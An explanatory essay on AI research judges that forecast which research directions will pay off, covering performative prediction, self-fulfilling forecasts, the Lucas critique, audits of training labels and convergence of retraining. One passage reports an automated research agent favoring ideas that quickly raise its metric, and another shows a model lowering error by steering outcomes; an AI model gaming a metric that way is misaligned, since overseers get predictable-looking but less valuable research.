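# Research directions chosen by AI: performative prediction and the Lucas critique

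## How a prediction about research can change what research achieves

A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a standard example from lending in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, the bank charges that customer more interest, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. A navigation app predicts that a back road will be fastest, enough drivers take it, and the road jams. Machine learning researchers have studied such cases under the name "performative prediction" since 2020. Economists took up the problem in the 1920s, chiefly asking whether anyone can publish a correct forecast about people who will read it.

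The same effect can occur in research when a forecast of what will pay off also determines what researchers try. A *research judge* is a model that ranks research ideas or directions by their predicted payoff. It learns from *payoff labels*, which are recorded outcomes such as citations, a gain on a benchmark (a standard test) or an expert's preference. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained compact language models as research judges that compare ideas and forecast which will do better. The training data were leaderboard records from Papers with Code, a site that tracked the best scores on machine learning tests. The judges matched or beat much larger models. The paper proposes using them as reward models for AI agents, which would then adjust their research to raise the judge's score.

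Such a model could help automated research agents decide what to run next and which directions to abandon. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), these decisions are harder for current agents than proposing variations, running jobs and editing code, which they do well. Without outside direction, they tend to settle into small refinements of whatever already works best.

### A laboratory with two directions

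In a hypothetical laboratory, automated researchers (AI agents that propose experiments, run them and write up the results) share a fixed supply of computing time. The laboratory divides that time between two research directions, A and B, on the advice of a research judge. This case is plausible because, as Owen and Bye (2026) note in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, leading AI companies say they are building automated researchers.

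The loop starts when the judge scores the directions. Suppose it gives a typical project in A a 60% chance of success and a typical project in B 40%. The laboratory then shifts computing time toward A, so that it can run eight projects there and two in B. At the end of the month, the records hold eight outcomes from A and two from B. The next judge trains on those records, and its scores determine the following month's split of computing time.

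This can happen even when the judge is careful. The new judge has a fair amount of data on A and almost none on B, where a single lucky project changes the success rate by fifty percentage points. It may also credit A with successes that were due to the extra computing time. If the laboratory had split the time the other way, B might now have the better record, but there is no way to tell from the database.

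Engineers have met part of this problem in practice. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes an automated research system for search ranking and lists a "myopic feedback loop" among the system's weaknesses. The agent can favor ideas that quickly improve the metric, and those gains reinforce directions that a human scientist would find uninteresting. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a whole research world in which language models play the researchers, and resources, collaborations and the scientific record all follow from earlier decisions. But the simulation follows rules its designers chose, and the evidence from real science is incomplete. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) documents that AI-associated material enters the scholarly record and that later AI systems reuse papers and reviews, but nobody has yet demonstrated the complete causal loop. In the invented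 laboratory, the loop is complete by design because the same organization allocates computing time and keeps the records.

### Forecasts that come true and forecasts that defeat themselves

A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site. When the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. In the laboratory, a high score for direction A brings it more attempts and better tools, and A may succeed only because of them. A low score for direction B can also be self-fulfilling, since a direction with no computing time produces no results.

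A self-negating forecast sets off reactions that make it wrong. If every laboratory's judge favors A, so many teams work on A that the easy results run out and later teams find little left. Such a failure can be good. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them, and the districts want those forecasts to fail. A laboratory could likewise treat a low score for B as a reason to fix whatever is holding B back.

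There is decent evidence that AI systems tend to choose the same research projects. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 AI agents each chose their own AI safety project. Their choices were as concentrated as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. When the same agents assigned weights to a list of options and let a random number generator pick, the figure rose to about 890. Since that exceeds the number of agents, it presumably describes the pool of projects they were in effect drawing from, not the number they chose.

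Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas, always with instructions to be novel. They then measured how far apart the ideas were in a numerical representation of their meaning. The average distance was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers in the same research areas. The 7.5% gap is modest, but it held for every agent design, every model and 11 of 12 scientific fields.

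Both experiments measure how closely choices cluster, but they don't show that returns fall. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) addresses returns more directly. Its main argument is stated in its title, and it also finds that attention in computer science has narrowed sharply since 2017.

Whether a forecast draws people toward a research direction or drives them away depends on who reads it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Research has both kinds. One team joins A because it expects the best tools and colleagues to be there soon, while another stays away for fear that somebody else will publish first.

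### Whether a published forecast can be correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting is impossible because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted by the historian Walter Friedman and reprinted in *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible*, 2019). He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do. Similarly, a forecaster who publishes a price forecast changes what traders do. If the forecaster corrects for that and publishes again, traders react to the correction, and so on without end. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Morgenstern believed that this distinguished the social world from the natural one. Astronomers' predictions, for example, don't change when an eclipse occurs.

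In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon answered him in one on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. They asked whether a public prediction could still come true after people reacted to it.

Let *p* be the published forecast, a number from 0 to 1, such as the chance that a project in direction A succeeds. Let R(*p*) be the actual chance once everyone has reacted to the forecast. The forecast is correct, or self-consistent, if R(*p*) = *p*. Suppose that R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump, and let g(*p*) = R(*p*) − *p*.

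- At *p* = 0 the difference is R(0), which is zero or more, because a chance cannot be negative.
- At *p* = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which is zero or less, because a chance cannot exceed 1.

By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere. The forecast is correct wherever g is zero. The general version, for several quantities, relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

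If R(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, setting R(*p*) equal to *p* gives 0.5*p* = 0.2, so *p* = 0.4. If the judge announces 0.4 for direction A, then A succeeds 40% of the time. If it announces 0.8, A gains support but succeeds only 60% of the time, less often than forecast. This formula can be read as a case of the "drift" model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), in which the true chance moves some fraction of the way from its undisturbed value toward the forecast. An undisturbed value of 0.4 and a fraction of one half give 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Under drift, announcing a forecast that would have been accurate if kept private doesn't make it inaccurate.

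In this example, the errors in Morgenstern's endless regress shrink. Announcing 0.8 produces a result of 0.6, announcing 0.6 produces 0.5, and announcing 0.5 produces 0.45, so the error halves each time. Under the theorem, however, a correct forecast can exist even when repeated corrections never reach it. If R(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a series that starts at 0.8 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 is a correct forecast. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to describe a series of corrections that converges on its target, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it.

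So the theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

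The proof also fails without continuity. Suppose the laboratory and its rivals all apply a cutoff. Below a score of 0.5 they do little work on A, and the few projects there succeed 80% of the time. At 0.5 or above they all move into A, and the success rate drops to 20%. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, so no correct forecast exists. Real reactions may often be this abrupt. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that Henshel concluded in 1995 that the 1954 result rarely applies because it assumes smooth reactions.

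Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found a way around the problem by letting the forecaster randomize. In the cutoff example, a judge could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.50 the other half. The average forecast would be 0.495, close to A's average success rate of 0.5. This is a weaker kind of correctness, since anyone who looked at the two announcements separately would find both far off. The paper's worked cases therefore guarantee agreement only on checks that vary continuously with the forecast, and a check that varies gradually barely distinguishes 0.49 from 0.50.

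Even a correct forecast may be a poor one to act on. With R(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, announcing 0.4 is accurate, but announcing 1 would raise A's success rate to 0.7. The problem is worse when more than one forecast would be correct. Let R(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which describes a direction where weak support achieves little and strong support almost guarantees success. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct. A judge that announces 0 is always right, but the direction never succeeds, though it would have succeeded every time under a forecast of 1.

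The middle forecast, 0.5, has a different problem. It is right on average, but each project is a coin toss. The average squared error on this curve is 4*p*²(1 − *p*)², which is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at 0.5. Perdomo proves that this can happen in general: a forecaster's stated chances can match the observed frequencies on every test while the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest error of any available forecast. Retraining would not help, because the judge's forecasts already match the frequencies in its own data.

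### Three sources of change in research payoffs

Payoffs can also shift for reasons unrelated to the judge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say explicitly that performative prediction covers only one cause of changing data, the use of a model. In the laboratory, that cause is the judge's own choices. For example, A's success rate can rise because A received more computing time, or fall because its high score led many others to work on it.

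Payoffs also change when researchers start to work differently. Owen and Bye tested whether recent AI models could discover a machine learning technique to rival one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but it shows how a record of payoffs can go out of date. Records from agents at that level would undervalue directions that need original ideas, and the error would grow as the agents improved, even if the laboratory never changed its split between A and B.

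This problem is closely related to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy can fail under another because people change their behavior. Pilot results that predicted a project's later value when human researchers chose the projects may therefore stop predicting it when automated researchers choose them.

Outside events are the remaining source. A rival may publish the result that A was pursuing, or a new invention may redirect a whole field. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, AI's share of computer science publications rose from 40% that year to over 55% in 2025, while the shares of theory and systems research fell. A judge trained on citations from those years would reflect that shift,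 even though no research judge caused it.

If direction A's success rate drops from one quarter to the next, the cause could be crowding or a change in how the agents work. A table of successes and failures looks the same in either case, but the right response differs. Crowding is a reason to send some agents to B, whereas a change in how the agents work is a reason to distrust the older records for both directions.

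## Recording what a research judge has learned from

Whether old records can be trusted depends on how they were produced, so anyone who builds or inherits a research judge should first audit the records it learned from. The audit should establish which payoff label the judge learned to predict, who chose the research that was labeled, and where the judge's own choices could later enter the record. It should also list the outcomes missing from the record, since a judge can't learn from projects that nobody ran or wrote up.

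Most published judges compare two ideas and pick the one they predict will have the higher label. Developers often show each pair twice, in both orders, and give credit only if the model is right both times. This catches models that favor whichever idea comes first. A model that guesses at random each time would then score 25% instead of 50%.

### Citations

Citations are easy to collect in bulk. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million arXiv preprints. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and roughly the same date, so neither has more citations just because it is older or in a busier field. The researchers kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that had 25, but not with one that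 had 30.

The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the training procedure samples several answers and compares each one's reward with the group average. If three answers out of four are right, the average is 0.75, so training moves the model slightly toward each correct answer and more strongly away from the wrong one.

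The best judge was right on 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, compared with 71.7% for the same model before training. Training also helped when Tong and colleagues tested pairs linked to the same faculty member, so the judge does more than recognize famous authors. A laboratory in another field should know that 83% of the training pairs come from physics, although accuracy on the 2025 computer science papers was 85.7%.

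It is harder to establish what the label measures. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the oldest of those papers was about a year and a half old. A judge can do well on this test and still miss work that takes ten years to gain recognition. The same judge also picked the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time, as measured by a score that counts mentions in news, social media and similar places. That may reflect broad judgment, or it may mean that early citations and publicity are closely related.

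Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model. They gave this model a highly cited paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. If one of eight ideas beats five of the other seven, it earns 5/7, or about 0.71. This stage uses no citation data, so the reward depends only on the judge's preferences.

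After this training, the larger idea generator beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. But three language models judged those comparisons, and nobody carried out the ideas. Training the generator against an ordinary model that had never seen the citation pairs gave a win rate of 73.0%. So the citation data account for 8.5 percentage points of the win rate, and the rest would have come from optimizing against almost any competent judge.

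The generator starts from papers that are already highly cited, which matters for the audit because a follow-up paper normally cites the work it follows. If researchers wrote up many of the generator's ideas, they would add citations to the papers at the top of the ranking, and the next judge would train on those counts. This hasn't been shown to happen, but nothing in the training procedure would prevent it.

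### Benchmark results

Benchmark results come closer to showing whether an idea works, which is what a laboratory wants to know. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labeled the one that did better on most of the reported benchmarks as the winner. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and every test pair included at least one idea published after the base model's training data ended. Their system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that also searches older papers, reached 77% accuracy, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

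Wen and colleagues also compared the system with human experts on 45 pairs from language processing. The system got 29 pairs right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). When they instead took the best-performing expert on each topic, the experts got 27, two fewer than the system. Choosing the best experts after seeing the answers inflates their score, but 45 pairs are too few to support a precise ranking either way.

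What a research judge learns depends partly on who selected the research. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, because results from different papers often rest on different settings. This is sensible, but a paper that introduces a method usually reports that it beats its rivals, and authors seldom write up new methods that lost. A judge could therefore score well by working out which method the authors were promoting. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, which is evidence against the crudest form of this shortcut. Their finding doesn't address failures that no paper reports, which are missing from both the training and test sets.

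The best evidence on that point comes from a small set of unpublished ideas, half by language processing experts and half by an AI agent. For an earlier study, researchers had implemented every idea, however promising it looked, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons, or 63.6%. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, or chance, to the 77% it scored on the main test.

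*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses a finer label, the result on one particular benchmark. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas come from leaderboards, and its best small model reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But the test ideas come from the same years as the training ideas, so this result is weak evidence of forecasting ability. On a separate test drawn from papers of 2024 and later, outside language processing, the same model scored 45.7%, level with GPT-5. That test also changed the field and the rule for forming pairs, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to time.

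Papers with Code shut down soon after the researchers copied its leaderboards, so a judge trained on them will get no new outcomes from that source. A replacement site may attract different contributors and record different failures.

### Journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) train a judge on editorial decisions rather than citations, because citations build up over years and partly reflect the journal's prestige. For eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers and reduced each published article to a short pitch, with its methods, results, authors and journal removed. The judge predicts the tier from the pitch, and a random guess is right 25% of the time.

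Accuracy on articles published after June 2025 ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best judge reached 59.2%. When 48 journal editors and board members rated the same pitches, their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. The comparison is a little unfair to the editors, because the judge had trained on 4,479 examples of this sorting task and each editor rated only eight pitches. Still, it shows that the publishing record contains patterns that experienced editors can't reproduce from a pitch alone.

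Those regularities shift even when people make all the decisions. Gong and colleagues trained another management judge on records from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the recent articles. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to 46.7%, and this judge predicted the top tier about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards at the leading journals, but some of the drop may be due to the older training set being about a quarter smaller.

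The data include only published articles, so manuscripts that were rejected and never published are missing. Gong and colleagues also warn that a judge may learn the journals' documented preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

They suggest that journals fast-track or reject the submissions on which the judge is most confident and leave the uncertain ones to human reviewers. The judge is about 95% accurate on the tenth of cases where it is most confident. But as soon as a journal adopts the scheme, its decisions on the confident cases are the judge's predictions. A later judge trained on those decisions would predict the decisions on such cases even more accurately, whether or not the original predictions had been right.

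### Expert preferences

Where no measurable outcome exists, developers ask experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton use 92 pairs of AI safety proposals to test whether models can tell which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher prefers. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models did not clearly beat chance.

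To produce the labels, ten researchers scored 135 proposals, and at first they agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgments that the researchers then held with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only these judgments, and only where the two proposals' scores differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. These filters make the test more reliable but remove the contested proposals, which might include the ones where good judgment matters most.

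The preferences are human, but the proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, which inferred the questions behind human proposals and wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, done largely by the same model, left three per question for the researchers to see. An AI system's choices therefore shaped the data before any human expressed a preference, and the proposals Opus 4.6 discarded have no labels. The benchmark also contains no results from carrying out the proposals, so a judge that matched the experts perfectly would have learned which proposals they prefer, but not necessarily which ones work.

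### Resemblance to later research

Another approach treats the papers a field publishes next as the correct answer. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers. They scored new proposals by their similarity to the closest 2025 paper. Training raised their strongest model's score from 63.0 to 69.7. In 60 blind comparisons between the model's proposals and ones derived from published papers, experts preferred each kind 25 times and called the other 10 ties. So the score has some connection to quality, but it gives no credit for a good direction that nobody pursued.

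In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to whole research communities. They took the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had AI agents, built on six language models, write more than 90,000 proposals from it. They then compared the proposals with papers the same communities published between January and August 2026.

Citation matching measures how much each proposal's references overlap with those of the most similar 2026 paper, and how much each paper's references overlap with those of the most similar proposal. Idea matching breaks each document into parts, such as its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and checks how many parts of the human papers appear in similar proposals. Rare matches count for more. For a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another.

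The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is low. In machine learning systems, for example, the 2026 papers scored 20.8% on citations and 13.6% on ideas against one another, so 18% of the human level on ideas means almost no overlap. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped. The agents were much better at finding the problems people worked on than the approaches those people took.

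The 2026 authors had a clear advantage over the agents because they could read each other's work during the year and the agents could not. Yet the four models that may have seen 2026 papers in training matched fewer human ideas than the two older models. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most but received the lowest quality ratings from human reviewers, which suggests that matching may be a poor measure of research taste. On this evidence, a judge trained to reward matching would have preferred the proposals that experts liked least.

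#### Are unmatched proposals overlooked or just weak?

A proposal that resembles no 2026 paper could be an opportunity the community missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026, without telling them which were which. Half of the documents had a counterpart in the other group.

On a 100-point scale, proposals trailed human papers by about 11 points in overall rating, whether or not they had a counterpart. In the ratings for execution, matched proposals trailed matched papers by 8 points on feasibility and 15 on expected success, while the gaps for unmatched documents were 15 and 26. About a third of the increase in the expected-success gap came from unmatched papers scoring higher than matched ones, and the rest came from unmatched proposals scoring lower.

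Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions and not overlooked opportunities, which is reasonable as a statement about averages. But the reviewers were forecasting success, and nobody ran the proposals to check. The experts in Wen and colleagues' comparison did no better than chance when they forecast which of two methods would work. The blinding in Zhong and colleagues' study was also incomplete, as reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated. Individual proposals can also differ from the average. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal 75 out of 100 and took it for a human paper. A laboratory could reasonably use these results to put a lower prior on unmatched ideas, but dropping them altogether would be a mistake, because it would then never have a record of one that turned out to be good.

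### What accuracy on later papers shows

The judges that predict citations, benchmark results and journal tiers all have some success on research that appeared after their training data, so they have not merely memorized old results. This shows that patterns learned from one period carry over to the next in a field where people mostly choose the research directions, but not that a judge would be equally accurate once its scores determined who gets resources.

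Suppose the laboratory with two directions has 100 pairs of proposals and a judge that picks the better one 83% of the time. If the laboratory runs both projects in every pair, it will find the judge's 17 mistakes. If it runs only the projects the judge picks, it will find none, because it will never run the better project in those 17 pairs, and it can't calculate the judge's accuracy from the 100 outcomes it has. In all the published tests, both projects could be compared because both papers in every pair already existed, regardless of which one the judge picked.

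Allocation also changes the mix of comparisons. Tests tend to use pairs with a clear winner. For the 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues used only pairs in which one paper had at least twice the citations of the other. A laboratory choosing among its ten best proposals faces much closer calls. On leaderboard pairs, the best small model was right 86% of the time when the gap was moderate and 71% when it was small. So accuracy in use would probably be lower than the published figure even if the judge had no influence on the outcomes.

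The judge does have influence, and separating a project's promise from the effect of the support it receives requires separate methods. If the laboratory also trains an idea generator against the judge, as Tong and colleagues did, the judge will mostly evaluate ideas written to score well with it. Its accuracy on papers written by people who had never heard of it is weak evidence of its accuracy on those ideas.

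Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished ideas is the closest to what a laboratory needs, because researchers ran every idea regardless of any score. This took experts roughly 3,600 hours and produced 33 usable comparisons, which explains why such tests are rare.

### How much of the choosing AI already does

The argument above assumes that people chose most of the research in the existing records, which seems safe for anything up to 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Those sessions cover all kinds of coding, and the division of decisions may be different in research.

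Over the same months, Claude became better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test measures the quality of Claude's choices rather than how often people delegate to it, but a higher score gives a laboratory more reason to delegate.

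Which projects the models choose matters as much as how often they choose. If their projects cluster as closely as the AI-generated ideas that Tang and Yang measured, records from AI-led research will cover a narrower range of projects than human records do, and a judge trained on them will have learned little about projects outside that range.

An audit should therefore record the date of each outcome and whether a person or a model chose the project. Without both fields, nobody can later separate the human-led part of the record from the rest, and new benchmarks built from it will have the same problem. The table below gives a starting point for each type of label.

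| Payoff label | Who selected the research | Missing outcomes | How the judge could affect the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, used by Tong and colleagues | Authors chose the projects, and later authors chose what to cite | Projects that nobody wrote up; influence that takes many years; pairs with similar counts | An idea generator trained by the judge produces follow-up papers that cite work already at the top |
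| Benchmark results, used by Wen and colleagues and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* | Authors ran the methods and decided which to report | Failed methods that no paper or leaderboard reports; results since Papers with Code closed | A laboratory implements only the ideas the judge ranks highly, so only those ideas receive scores |
| Journal tier, used by Gong and colleagues | Authors chose the projects; editors and reviewers chose the articles | Manuscripts that never appeared; whether the findings held up | Journals fast-track or reject submissions on the judge's advice, and those decisions become new labels |
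| Expert preference, used by Baig and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and did most of the filtering; ten researchers rated the remainder | Any experimental result; proposals discarded before the researchers saw them | A model decides which proposals experts see, and so which ones can have a label |
| Resemblance to later papers, used by Wang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues | Researchers who published after the cutoff date | Good directions that nobody pursued | Papers based on the system's proposals join the later literature and make similar proposals look prescient |

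## Modelling the feedback and checking whether retraining settles

An audit can show how a research judge might affect its own payoff labels, but not how strong the effect is. A laboratory that keeps retraining its judge also needs to know whether the judge and the data will settle, and whether the result will be good. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a framework for these questions in the paper that introduced the term "performative prediction".

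### Stable judges and optimal judges

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that would result from deploying that model. In the laboratory, a data point *z* is a project together with its outcome, so D(θ) covers both the mix of projects that researchers run under judge θ and how those projects turn out. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

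The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on *z*, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* comes from D(θ).

The parameters enter twice, because changing them changes both the forecasts and the data. This gives two different standards for a good model.

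- A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if it minimizes the average loss on D(θₛ), the data it produces. Here the data stay fixed while we compare models, so retraining on them would return θₛ again.
- A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes PR(θ). Here we compare each model on the data that it would itself produce.

A laboratory can check stability from its own records by deploying a judge, waiting for the outcomes, retraining and seeing whether the judge changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because the laboratory would need the data that every other judge would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in the data contradicts it, although a better model may exist. Economists have a related idea, the self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs fit everything observed but may be wrong about actions never taken.

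Perdomo and colleagues call the usual cycle of retraining *repeated risk minimization*. Each new model minimizes the average loss on the data that the previous model produced, so a stable model is a fixed point of the cycle.

### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues show that the two standards differ by using a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic can describe a research judge. Suppose half of a laboratory's projects are in direction A and half in direction B. The judge has one parameter, θ, and forecasts a success rate of 0.5 + θ for A and 0.5 − θ for B.

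If the judge had no influence, A would succeed 70% of the time and B 30%, which is 0.2 on either side of one half. But its scores also attract support to A and drive it away from B, with a feedback strength of 0.2. The actual success rates are:

- 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ for A
- 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2θ for B

With squared loss, retraining matches the forecasts to the observed rates, so the new θ is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one. If θ starts at 0, meaning the judge has no preference, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the judge forecasts 75% for A and 25% for B, and both forecasts are correct.

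The optimal judge is a different one. In this example PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| | Stable judge | Optimal judge |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast for A | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual success rate of A | 75% | 76.7% |
| Actual success rate of B | 25% | 23.3% |
| Squared error from wrong forecasts | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Squared error from chance | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
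| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |
| Success rate over all projects | 50% | 50% |

The optimal judge's forecasts are exaggerated, and its forecast for A is almost seven points too high. It still has the lower risk because the exaggeration pushes A's success rate up and B's down. Outcomes are easier to predict when success rates are further from 50%, and the resulting drop in chance error is larger than the error added by the inaccurate forecasts.

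### Low error and valuable research

The bottom row of the table matters most to a laboratory. It shows that half of all projects succeed under either judge, so the optimal judge makes research more predictable but no more successful.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose the laboratory raises B's success rate from 25% to 50% without harming A, which stays at 75%. The overall success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. But B's outcomes are now harder to predict, so the lowest possible average squared error rises from 0.1875 to about 0.219, which counts as a worse result under performative risk.

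*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a more extreme case, in which the average outcome always equals the forecast, so every model is stable. Outcomes vary more when the forecast is high, so the optimal model forecasts zero for everything. If the outcome is the payoff of research, a laboratory that follows the optimal model never produces anything, as with the earlier forecast of 0 that was always right.

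Medicine has the same problem with much higher stakes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look accurate.

In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, a model can lower its error by learning about the data or by steering the data toward outcomes that are easier to predict. A laboratory should therefore track the value of its research separately from the judge's accuracy and be suspicious of any gain in accuracy that appears only after deployment.

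### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three conditions.

- *The loss is smooth.* When the data or the parameters change by some amount, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times that amount.
- *The loss is strongly convex.* It is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least γ, so each dataset has one best model and the loss gets steeper further away from it.
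- *The feedback is weak.* The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can shift: the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Retraining settles if ε is below γ/β.

The distance between two distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one into the other.

The proof compares two judges, θ and φ. Retraining each one on the data it produced gives the judges G(θ) and G(φ).

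1. On the data from φ, the best model is G(φ), so the average slope of the loss there is zero. (If the best model lies at the edge of the allowed range, a similar inequality does the same job.)
2. Keep the model at G(φ) but switch to the data from θ. The data shift by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, where the double bars mean distance. By smoothness, the slope is now at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. On the data from θ, the best model is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
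4. Steps 2 and 3 describe the same slope, so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two judges by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed point theorem implies that there is exactly one stable judge and that retraining converges to it.

In the example with directions A and B, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the factor is 0.2. The distances from the stable value of 0.25 were 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, each a fifth of the one before. This result needs stronger assumptions than Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem, which only needed continuity, but it gives a way to find the fixed point as well as proving that one exists.

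### A field that crowds and empties

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can make the retrained model jump between extremes forever.

Their simplest example of failure is an extreme version of the earlier case in which laboratories crowd into a direction once its forecast reaches 0.5. Every project succeeds if the forecast is below that cutoff and fails if it is at or above it. A judge trained on the successes forecasts 1, so teams crowd into the direction and their projects fail. The next judge, trained on those failures, forecasts 0, and the teams leave. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each is as wrong as a forecast can be. No stable judge exists, just as no correct forecast existed in the earlier case, and no finite ε can bound the jump at the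 cutoff.

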